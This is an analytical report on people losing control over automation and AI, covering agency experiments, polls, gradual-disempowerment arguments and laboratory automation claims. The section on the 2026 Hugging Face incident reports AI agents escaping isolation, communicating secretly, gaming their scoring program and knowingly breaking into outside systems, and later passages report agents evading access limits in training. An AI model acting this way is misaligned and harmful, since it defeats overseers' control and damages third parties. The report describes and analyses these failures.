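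This reply is about power rather than understanding. A passenger who studied aeronautics would still have no say in the timetable, and a regulator who can ground a fleet protects people who don't know how an engine works. Ignorance matters more when something goes wrong, because people who don't know how a system works may not know what to demand or from whom. Winner also doubted that any intellectual tool would help. The biologist Ludwig von Bertalanffy had hoped a general theory of systems would reunite the sciences, but later complained that it had become another specialism.

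### Doing less and feeling less in control

People also judge how much control they have by how much they do. The sense of agency is the feeling of causing events through one's own actions. Psychologists can measure it by asking people directly or by using an effect called intentional binding, in which the time between a movement and its result seems shorter when the movement is voluntary. A longer estimate of that time therefore suggests a weaker sense of agency.

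In *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012) used both measures in a simulated flight task. Thirteen people from a French aerospace laboratory, none with particular flying expertise, watched an aircraft follow a set path. When another aircraft got in the way, theirs had to change heading. The computer always detected the conflict, but its share of the remaining work varied.

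| Level of automation | Choosing the new heading | Entering it | Engaging the command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Person | Person | Person |
| Second | Computer | Person | Person |
| Third | Computer | Computer | Person |
| Highest | Computer | Computer | Computer |

Each participant did nine trials at each level. A message showing whether the conflict was over appeared 0.75, 1.5 or 2.25 seconds after the command. Participants then estimated the delay between pressing the key and seeing the message. At the highest level they had no key to press, so they estimated the delay from a light and a sound that marked the computer's command. After each set of nine trials, they rated from 0 to 3 how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre.

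With each step up in automation, the time estimates got longer and the ratings got lower, except at the shortest delay, where the level of automation made no significant difference to the estimates.

The highest level is the least informative, because participants were timing from a different signal. But the three lower levels all ended with the same keypress, so the change between them probably came from losing the earlier steps of choosing and entering the heading. The two measures were also strongly correlated within each participant, with an average of −0.84. However, each correlation is based on only four points, and any two quantities that change steadily over four steps will be strongly correlated.

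The participants felt less and less that they had caused the manoeuvre, but this does not mean they were less able to reach their goal. They wanted to avoid the other aircraft, and the computer's suggested heading would do that. A beginner with this help might fly more safely than without it and still feel less in control. Berberian and colleagues left it to future research to test whether people who feel more in control also perform better.

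Two later reviews, *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions* and *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation*, report the result without testing new participants. The finding fits other experiments. According to *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?*, people felt the strongest sense of agency when they had many options and the weakest when they had only one. *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* mentions a proposal that this loss of agency is one reason operators struggle to take over from a machine that fails.

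*What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* also describes an experiment in which some people ordered others to act. Those who obeyed felt less agency than when they chose freely, and those who gave the orders felt less agency than when they acted themselves. If the same happens in large organisations, a manager who gives an order and a clerk who carries it out may both feel that they are not really the one acting. People could then commonly feel that nobody is in charge, even where the chain of command works perfectly.

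### How much control people say they have over AI

Pew Research Center (2025), an American polling organisation, asked 5,023 US adults in June 2025 how much control they thought they had over whether AI is used in their lives, and whether they were comfortable with their control over how it is used. The margin of error was 1.6 percentage points, and Pew had asked the same questions in August 2024.

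| Answer | August 2024 | June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| A great deal or quite a bit of control | 14% | 13% |
| Some | 27% | 30% |
| Not too much | 41% | 40% |
| None | 18% | 17% |
| Would like more control | 55% | 61% |
| Comfortable with the amount they have | 19% | 17% |
| Not sure whether they want more | 26% | 21% |

In Pew Research Center's *AI in Americans' lives* (2025), the share who felt they had little or no control hardly changed, but more people wanted greater control. They did not necessarily want less AI, since 73 per cent of respondents were willing to let it help them at least a little with everyday tasks.

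Ignorance does not seem to be the main source of the feeling, because many experts share it. In Pew Research Center's *Artificial intelligence in daily life* (2025), 46 per cent of AI experts said that they had little or no control over whether AI is used in their lives, compared with 59 per cent of the public in 2024. Knowledge may therefore help a little, although experts also differ from the public in other ways, such as their jobs. But since so many experts still felt that they had little say, Winner was right to care about power as well as understanding.

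The same comparison suggests that some complexity is concealed from the public. While 79 per cent of the experts thought that people in the United States interact with AI several times a day or more, only 27 per cent of the public thought they did so themselves. The experts were guessing about other people, so they may have been wrong. If they were right, many respondents were rating their control over something they often did not notice.

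These questions are about personal control, and a respondent who answers "none" may believe that technology companies have plenty. Another question in the 2025 survey comes closer to the feeling that nobody is in charge. Pew asked 1,515 people who rated AI's risks to society as high or very high for their main reason. About human control, 17 per cent said, for example, that AI would take over or that people had no control over it. A larger group, 27 per cent, worried that AI would erode people's abilities and their connections with one another.

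### Hidden patterns and strong authorities

According to compensatory control theory, people who feel they lack personal control make up for it by believing more strongly that something else is in control, such as God, a government or a hidden order in events. If the theory is right, someone who feels helpless when dealing with a complex system would be inclined to see a plan behind it, and would welcome an authority that promised to take charge.

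The early evidence looked strong. Whitson and Galinsky's *Lacking control increases illusory pattern perception* (2008) reported six experiments in which people who lacked control were more likely to see images in random dots, false correlations in stock market information, and conspiracies. *Loss of Control Increases Belief in Precognition* reported that people who had lost control believed more in the power to foresee the future, and that this belief made people feel more in control.

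In the best-known experiment, also from 2008, Aaron Kay and colleagues had participants recall an episode from their lives, chosen to strengthen or weaken their sense of control. Participants whose sense of control had weakened then reported a stronger belief in a God who controls events. The effect disappeared when the questions described God as a creator instead.

But this experiment had only nine people in each group. Hoogeveen, Wagenmakers and colleagues (2019), in *Compensatory control and religious beliefs*, calculated that an experiment of that size had a 12 to 17 per cent chance of detecting an effect as large as later studies suggested. They repeated it with 829 people in the Netherlands and the United States and found moderate to strong evidence of no effect. Kay co-authored the paper, so the result is hard to dismiss as the work of opponents. FORRT's catalogue of replications,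 in its entry *God and the government*, lists this as the only attempt to repeat the original study. Hoogeveen and colleagues also count seven earlier studies that included the same test within a larger design, with mixed results.

The claim that people see more illusory patterns when they feel less in control has also held up poorly. Van Elk and Lodder's *Experimental manipulations of personal control do not increase illusory pattern perception* (2018) reported seven experiments on magical thinking, conspiracy beliefs, paranormal beliefs and the tendency to detect agents. Threats to people's sense of control had no overall effect on any of these. They also reanalysed an earlier summary of 55 studies and found strong signs of publication bias, the tendency for studies that find an effect to be published more often. Correcting for it reduced the average correlation from 0.26 to 0.186. An effect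 of that size would explain only about 3.5 per cent of the variation in people's answers (0.186²).

These failures do not refute the whole theory. As Van Elk and Lodder suspected, spending a few minutes recalling an episode may do little to change how much control people feel they have. A war or years of unemployment might do much more. Hoogeveen and colleagues found that Americans who felt less control over their lives believed more strongly in a controlling God, but Dutch participants showed no such pattern. The American result could also arise because believing that God controls events leads people to credit themselves with less control.

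The theory is therefore a weak basis for claiming that people who feel powerless over AI will turn to a strong leader. In the October 2026 poll reported by the Los Angeles Times, about eight in ten US adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. A simpler explanation for this than compensation is that a government can make rules for an AI company and one person can't. Americans also don't seem to have much faith in the government to do this. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that 67 per cent of the 5,119 US adults surveyed that February had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively.

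### Felt control and actual control

To judge whether a person's feeling of control is correct, researchers need to know how much control the person really has. In the laboratory, they can measure this by counting how often a result follows an action and how often it occurs without one. *Using Mobile Phones to Examine and Enhance Perceptions of Control* points out that researchers can almost never know this outside the laboratory.

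Suppose a light comes on after 15 of 20 presses of a button, and also on 15 of 20 occasions when nobody presses it. The chance is 75 per cent either way, so the button gives no control. With a second button, the light comes on after 8 of 20 presses but on only 2 of 20 occasions without a press. Pressing this button raises the chance from 10 to 40 per cent, so it gives real but limited control.

In the experiments in *Inducing illusory control ensures persistence when rewards fade*, participants had no real control over a light bulb, but they rated their control more highly the more often it came on. Those who felt more control also kept trying for longer as the rewards shrank.

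Reliable automation may similarly make users feel in control even if their own input makes no difference, because the machine nearly always delivers what they want. But in the flight experiment, people felt less control as they did less, which suggests that automation can also weaken that feeling. *The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control* supports the idea that the feeling depends on the quality of the help as well as the amount.

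Behaviour can also be misleading. In a 1975 study, the psychologist Ellen Langer found that people who had chosen their own lottery ticket were more reluctant to give it up, apparently because they thought choosing it had improved their chances. But *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* (2020) points out that they may simply have liked the picture or letter on their ticket, or feared they would regret giving it up if it won.

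Felt and actual control can combine in four ways.

| | Has control | Has little or no control |
|---|---|---|
| Feels in control | A participant in the flight experiment chooses, enters and engages a new heading | A participant believes that pressing a button works a light that comes on regardless |
| Does not feel in control | The crew of the USS John S. McCain believe that the steering has failed, although it works and they have an override button | A participant in the flight experiment watches the computer do everything |

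In August 1914, the Kaiser's chief of staff told him that the army could not change direction. The Kaiser may belong in the bottom left-hand cell too, but it is less clear how much control he really had.

Feeling out of control is still some evidence of a real lack of control if people who lack control feel this way more often than people who have it. Suppose a company has 200 operators, and only 100 of them could take over from its machines. If 60 of those who could not take over feel out of control, and so do 40 of those who could, the feeling is correct for 60 of the 100 operators who have it. Knowing that an operator feels out of control therefore raises the chance that the operator lacks control only from 50 to 60 per cent. The company would learn much more from a drill in which each operator tries to take over.

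## Artificial intelligence as the next step of automation

A company can drill its operators only if somebody there still knows how to do the job without the machine and can judge the result. Earlier automation usually left such people in place. Engineers specified a task in advance, such as weaving cloth or setting a train's route, and a machine did it. People kept the surrounding work, including deciding what the machine was for, checking its results and designing its successor.

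Artificial intelligence can take over parts of that surrounding work too. The same program can draft a contract, check someone else's for mistakes, and write software to sort contracts. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) compares AI with the calculator, which took over arithmetic but left people to understand when and how to use it. AI systems increasingly do the arithmetic and also understand when and how to use it.

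Artificial intelligence differs from earlier automation in degree, since automatic signalling already made some judgements about which train should go first. With earlier machines, people who gave up some decisions could still make higher-level ones. Signallers who stopped setting routes, for example, could still steer the software by placing reminders, so they lost operational decisions but kept tactical ones. But if a program also places the reminders, checks them and writes the next version of the software, it is less clear what higher-level decisions signallers would have left.

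### Losing a program and losing influence

In debates about AI, "loss of control" usually means that people can no longer constrain an AI system. Chin and colleagues found this meaning in much of the literature and contrasted it with losing control of what people care about, such as a reliable supply of food.

Either loss can happen without the other. If a program escapes from a laboratory's test environment for an afternoon, the laboratory has lost control of it, but voters and shoppers have as much influence as before. Even if every company in a country used AI that followed instructions perfectly, most people could lose influence because the companies no longer needed them as workers. Better methods of making AI follow instructions would prevent only the first loss.

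Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, likewise treats sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks. In the sudden kind, one very capable system causes a catastrophe. In the gradual kind, many systems and people interact, and nobody can trace the harm to one of them. His precedent for the gradual kind is the flash crash of May 2010, which took minutes but grew out of a move to automated trading that had taken years. The comparison is more useful for its timing than as a guide to the outcome, because prices recovered the same afternoon and people kept the power to change the market's rules.

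### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues hypothesize that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces their participation step by step, even if no AI system ever tries to seize power. They call this gradual disempowerment.

Kulveit and colleagues start by observing that these institutions give people much of what they want, though far from perfectly. This is partly because people influence them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. But Kulveit and colleagues think it matters more that institutions have always needed people's work, thought and cooperation. This need is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a modern society without it.

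People earn money by working and spend it on things they want, which gives firms a reason to supply those things. Wages and other payments for labour have made up about 60 per cent of US economic output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. If AI does the work instead, less of the money goes to workers, and firms have less reason to cater to them.

Workers could lose economic influence even as they grow richer. Suppose an economy produces 100 a year, of which workers receive 60. AI then raises output to 1,000 and cuts the workers' share to 10 per cent. They now receive 100, but nine tenths of the income goes elsewhere, and firms will increasingly serve whoever receives it. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. If output had only doubled, the same 10 per cent share would have given workers 20. They might then face absolute disempowerment,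 unable to afford necessities, especially if AI companies were bidding up the price of land and energy.

Competing firms, like the two insurers that dropped their human checks, have an obvious reason to make this change. Kulveit and colleagues give other reasons. A company can copy a program in moments but needs years to train a person. Employers also pay taxes on human labour and must follow rules about hours and safety, few of which apply to software. Expecting AI to replace workers can also help bring that about. Students who expect it to replace translators will study something else, so a company that later wants a human translator will find fewer of them.

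One objection is that the owners of AI companies are people too. If every household owned an equal share of those companies, households would keep their income and firms would keep serving them. Kulveit and colleagues accept that ownership or government payments could support people after their wages disappear. The economic step therefore shows that workers would lose influence as workers, but whether people in general would lose it depends on who owns the machines and whether the state protects that ownership or shares out the proceeds.

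Governments have needed people to pay taxes, serve as soldiers and work in their offices. Kulveit and colleagues, following the sociologist Charles Tilly, argue that this need led states to become more responsive to their citizens, for example by educating them and extending their political rights. Even a dictator depends on police officers, who may refuse an order to shoot. A government that taxed AI companies and used automated surveillance and weapons would depend on its citizens much less. If AI also drafted and interpreted the laws, citizens might find it harder to understand their rights, let alone defend them.

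The best evidence for this step comes from countries that depend on oil revenue. Their governments need little tax from citizens and can buy the loyalty of powerful groups, so they depend less on everyone else. But Norway has earned a great deal from oil and remained a democracy, perhaps because its democratic institutions predate the oil. Rich democracies also pay pensions to millions of people who will never work again. Kulveit and colleagues could fairly answer that pensioners vote and have working relatives, but this means that votes can protect people whose labour the state does not need. They therefore have to explain why votes would stop protecting people too.

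### Culture without human carriers

Culture, which shapes what people vote for, is supposed to be part of the explanation. Ideas and customs have always needed people to remember and repeat them. A belief that ruined every community that adopted it would tend to disappear with those communities, which has roughly limited how harmful a belief can be. Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI could remove this limit by creating, selecting and spreading ideas itself. It could do this faster than people learn to recognise the harmful ones.

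Their early example is "Sydney", an emotional and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, and developers trained new models on text that included those posts. A few lines of prompting could later bring out similar behaviour in other companies' models. This shows a pattern spreading partly through machines, but the pattern did little harm, and it spread because people found it interesting enough to share.

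Chin and colleagues cite firmer evidence that software can change what people want. In a 2023 field experiment with about 5,000 users of the social network X, switching from a chronological feed to an algorithmic one moved users' political attitudes in a conservative direction. The change persisted after they switched back. However, people at X designed the algorithmic feed and could redesign it, so the experiment may show users losing influence to a company more than people losing influence to machines.

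### How one loss could cause another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions may not reliably correct one another, because influence between them can work in either direction. The state can regulate the market and voters can restrain the state, but companies can also influence both. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their money to shape laws and public attitudes.

A remedy for one problem can create another. Suppose AI takes most jobs, and the government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income. This solves the economic problem, but citizens now depend on the government for their income, and the government no longer depends on them for money. Similarly, giving a government the power to protect people from manipulative AI content would also give it more power over what they read.

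How far such a process goes depends on how strongly each loss feeds the next. If AI companies gain 10 points of influence over policy, and each point helps them win another half point, they then gain 5 more, then 2.5, and the total approaches 20. If each point brought 1.2 more, the total would grow until they had all the influence. If each point instead provoked enough opposition to take half a point back, the total would settle at about 6.7. The total is 10/(1 − *r*) when *r* is between −1 and 1, where *r* is the number of points each point adds, or takes away if negative.

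These numbers are invented, but they show why examples of reinforcement are not enough. Tobacco lobbying proves that *r* can be positive, yet many governments eventually restricted smoking. Kulveit and colleagues can predict a permanent loss of influence only if the response is strong and lasting, or if new pressures keep arriving from outside.

### Dependence, and control by humanity as a whole

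*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a similar erosion of control and treats it as a threat to national security. AI first writes e-mails and later runs departments and supply chains. Business speeds up until only more AI can keep up. People lose the skills they would need to take over, and switching the systems off becomes as disruptive as switching off the power grid. Armed forces adopt AI too, because an army without it would be no match for one that had it. Each step looks sensible on its own, as in other cases of drift.

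Hendrycks and colleagues worry mainly that people could not withdraw from an AI-run economy, whereas Kulveit and colleagues worry mainly that it would stop serving them. On the first view, an economy that fed and housed everyone well would still count as a loss of control if nobody could safely leave it. The passage on erosion is short and offers no data, so it is better read as a description of a danger than as a forecast. Hendrycks and colleagues also discuss faster ways to lose control, such as someone deliberately releasing a dangerous system or automated AI research outpacing its safeguards.

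Humanity has no central authority and no agreed list of goals, so Chin and colleagues define its control as the collective ability to set goals and change them. They give the ozone layer as a case where this worked. Scientists found that certain chemicals were destroying it, governments agreed to ban them, and the layer gradually began to recover.

Chin and colleagues are also concerned about a lack of variety, because by late 2025 three companies supplied an estimated 88 per cent of the AI language models that businesses connected to their own software. If many banks relied on the same model, they could all misjudge a new kind of loan at once, much as a single cause can disable both a pump and its backup. Chin and colleagues suggest that an AI company's obligations should grow with its importance, as they already do for the largest banks.

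One view is that losses of control are common and usually survivable, so the important question is whether people can recover from them. This test is more useful than asking whether humanity is "in control", because anyone who runs a particular service can apply it.

### Resistance and slow adoption

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks Kulveit and colleagues have left out half of the feedback. In their scenario, each loss of human influence makes the next more likely, while people look on. Jedlička expects people to interpret what is happening, organise and fight back. English textile workers broke machines in 1811–1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023, American screenwriters went on strike partly over AI and demanded rules on its use. Many of the workers whom AI now threatens are highly skilled, which may make them better at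 organising.

Jedlička also doubts that the whole world would follow the same path. Europe has stronger employment protection, the Chinese Communist Party controls companies more tightly, and the United States has relied more on voluntary measures. He coins the term "social singularity" for the point at which people's expectations of advanced AI become strong enough to change its development, perhaps before it arrives. Predicting disempowerment could then help prevent it.

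Jedlička's criticism about the missing opposition is convincing. But his examples mostly show that people resist, not that they succeed, and he acknowledges that the direct effect of the machine-breaking was often short-lived. Screenwriters could strike effectively because studios needed scripts. If studios no longer needed writers, a strike would cost them nothing, which is what Kulveit and colleagues fear. Resistance is therefore likely to work best early on. Jedlička concedes that society might follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest interrupted it, and that failed unrest could strengthen the existing order.

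The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a calmer conclusion in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They separate the invention of AI methods from the building of useful products, and both from the adoption of those products. Adoption is slow because organisations have to change their procedures, training and legal arrangements. Electric motors, for example, brought factories little benefit until owners had redesigned the buildings and the work around them, which took decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI adoption to be similarly slow, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They think that more and more human work will consist of directing and checking AI, and that companies can control it with familiar methods such as audits, monitoring and limits on access.

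One case that Chin and colleagues describe fits this view quite well. The payments company Klarna introduced an AI assistant that handled 2.3 million customer conversations in its first month, and said it did the work of 700 people. It resolved routine queries in under two minutes, while human staff took 11. But service on unusual cases got much worse, and the chief executive admitted that cost-cutting had gone too far and promised to rehire people. As at Tesla, the automation had visibly failed the company, so the case doesn't show that a company would reverse profitable automation.

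Slow adoption would also not refute gradual disempowerment, which is slow by definition, though it would give people more time to notice and respond. Narayanan and Kapoor's more important claim is that people will keep effective control as their jobs turn into supervision. Research on human oversight gives reason to doubt that people will keep that control without considerable deliberate effort.

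| Account | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Kulveit and colleagues | People's share of income and decisions falls, even in a growing economy, and institutions become less responsive to them | Institutions keep serving people whose labour they no longer need |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Essential services become too dependent on AI to switch it off | Services regularly show that they can run without it |
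| Jedlička | Conflict, reversals and different paths in different countries | AI spreads in much the same way everywhere with little opposition |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Adoption takes decades, and people move into directing and checking AI | AI quickly takes over high-stakes work with little human direction |

In the short term, these predictions overlap. In a model that Kulveit and colleagues adapt from other economists, wages even rise at first and collapse only shortly before automation is complete. Higher wages in the next few years would therefore not distinguish between the accounts.

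### What the laboratories say they have automated

AI laboratories are the obvious place to look for automation that designs further automation. In *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, the AI company Anthropic said that its model Claude had written over 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May, up from the low single digits before February 2025.

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. "Led" refers to a level of automation at which Claude leads a piece of work under human supervision. Anthropic also noted that it had used its own models to rate the work.

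Both figures come from the company itself, and an AI company can benefit from looking advanced. They also measure different things. A programmer who describes a feature precisely and accepts 500 lines from Claude has written none of the code but made most of the decisions. Humans could therefore still have a great deal of control despite the code figure, or very little if nobody reads the changes, as sometimes happened at the company that doubled its output. The second figure better reflects who steers, but it depends much more on judgement.

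On 6 September 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, said in *Research acceleration* that it had reached the milestone of an "automated research intern", which it defined as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the work and set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human intervention.

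In an outside test reported in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, the research questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases can't establish a general limit, and newer models may do better. Together with the companies' own definitions, though, these cases suggest that by that summer machines had taken over operational decisions much faster than decisions about what was worth studying or whether an answer was good.

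### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI lost control of some of its agents for days. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was testing how well several models could find and exploit security weaknesses, with fewer safeguards than it applies to its public products. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. They got around both restrictions and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

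| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves a message for others on a shared internal service | Nobody, as far as OpenAI reports |
| Late May | Agents exchange messages and reach the internet | One OpenAI team sees some of this |
| 4–5 July | The agents' heavy use makes the service fail | The security team, which repairs it without grasping the wider problem |
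| By 8 July | Agents re-establish their message board | Nobody at OpenAI responds |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which discloses the attack on 16 July |
| 19 July | Agents gain control of an OpenAI research cluster | OpenAI's monitoring raises an alert, and staff begin to stop the tests |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and says so publicly | |

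The victim announced the attack three days before the alert that led OpenAI to its own agents. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reports that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some access credentials and was told that Hugging Face had already cancelled them.

At OpenAI's request, the research organisation METR investigated the agents' behaviour together with Redwood Research. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), METR counted about 1,200 agents that had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had taken part in the attack. Greenblatt (2026) writes in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that within four hours the agents found a general way to cheat on the test, and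 that they then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept their cheating.

This effort was pointless even for passing the test. Agents had read online that the scoring program would check how they had found an answer, but OpenAI's version did not. Some agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that attacking an outside company was probably unauthorised, but went ahead anyway.

OpenAI attributed the behaviour to four patterns. Agents cheated to get a higher score, persisted with tasks that seemed impossible, communicated without permission, and adopted one another's goals. The evidence on persistence is particularly clear, because 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack were ones OpenAI's models had never solved. Such tasks made up only 22 per cent of the test (198 of 898). OpenAI also found that cheating and unauthorised communication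 had become more common during training, and that training had rewarded some of the cheating.

CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that OpenAI concluded the incident was as much a failure of alignment, meaning that the models pursued goals their developers did not intend, as a failure of security. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) puts more emphasis on the signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. The team that saw the message board in late May had the crucial information, but it did not reach the leaders who handled the July failure, just as a warning had failed to reach Three Mile Island.

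These explanations are compatible, but they suggest different remedies, such as training models better, strengthening barriers or improving communication among staff. OpenAI announced measures on training, security and incident response. It also says in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that the guardrails on its public products would have detected the behaviour as unsafe. If so, more automation of the right kind would have given people more control, as it would have on the Spanish grid.

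The independent investigation was limited in time and scope. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that three investigators worked at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the missed signs in May and the company's response after 19 July, so the public account of OpenAI's conduct comes mostly from OpenAI itself.

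The incident is strong evidence that a developer can lose control of AI systems without noticing, even when the systems are not superhuman. One of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it a major warning shot and possibly the last. The incident is not evidence of gradual disempowerment, because it didn't reduce anyone's lasting influence over the economy or the state. It was also recoverable, since staff stopped the tests and isolated the model once they understood what was happening.

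### Pauses and a shelved release

People stopped the tests and also paused some training. OpenAI paused part of its training of new models for two weeks, Axios reported on 18 August, and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic, whose own models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests, said on 31 August that it had paused its riskier training tasks for several weeks.

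On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training got around a restriction on internet access and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and, according to the Press Trust of India, then paused other training and testing in which its most capable models use tools. The Associated Press linked the pause instead to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. On 28 September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the company had shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

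These decisions count against the claim that competition already makes stopping impossible. OpenAI gave up time and probably revenue while its rivals kept working. The decisions also give Jedlička some support, since alarm about AI was changing its development. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to pace its progress, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed.

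But the companies chose when to stop and can choose when to restart. In February 2026, Anthropic had dropped a pledge to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that it would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors, as one would expect from the example of the two insurers. On 3 September, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, though it restricted the most dangerous functions. Two days earlier, it had announced that this was its first model to reach the company's highest category of cybersecurity risk.

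The pauses also provide little evidence about dependence, because when a laboratory stops training a new model, its customers keep using the old one. Testing the worry that Hendrycks and colleagues raise would require switching off AI that people already rely on. A bank or a hospital could do this on a small scale by running one department without AI for a day each year and recording which jobs nobody could do any more.
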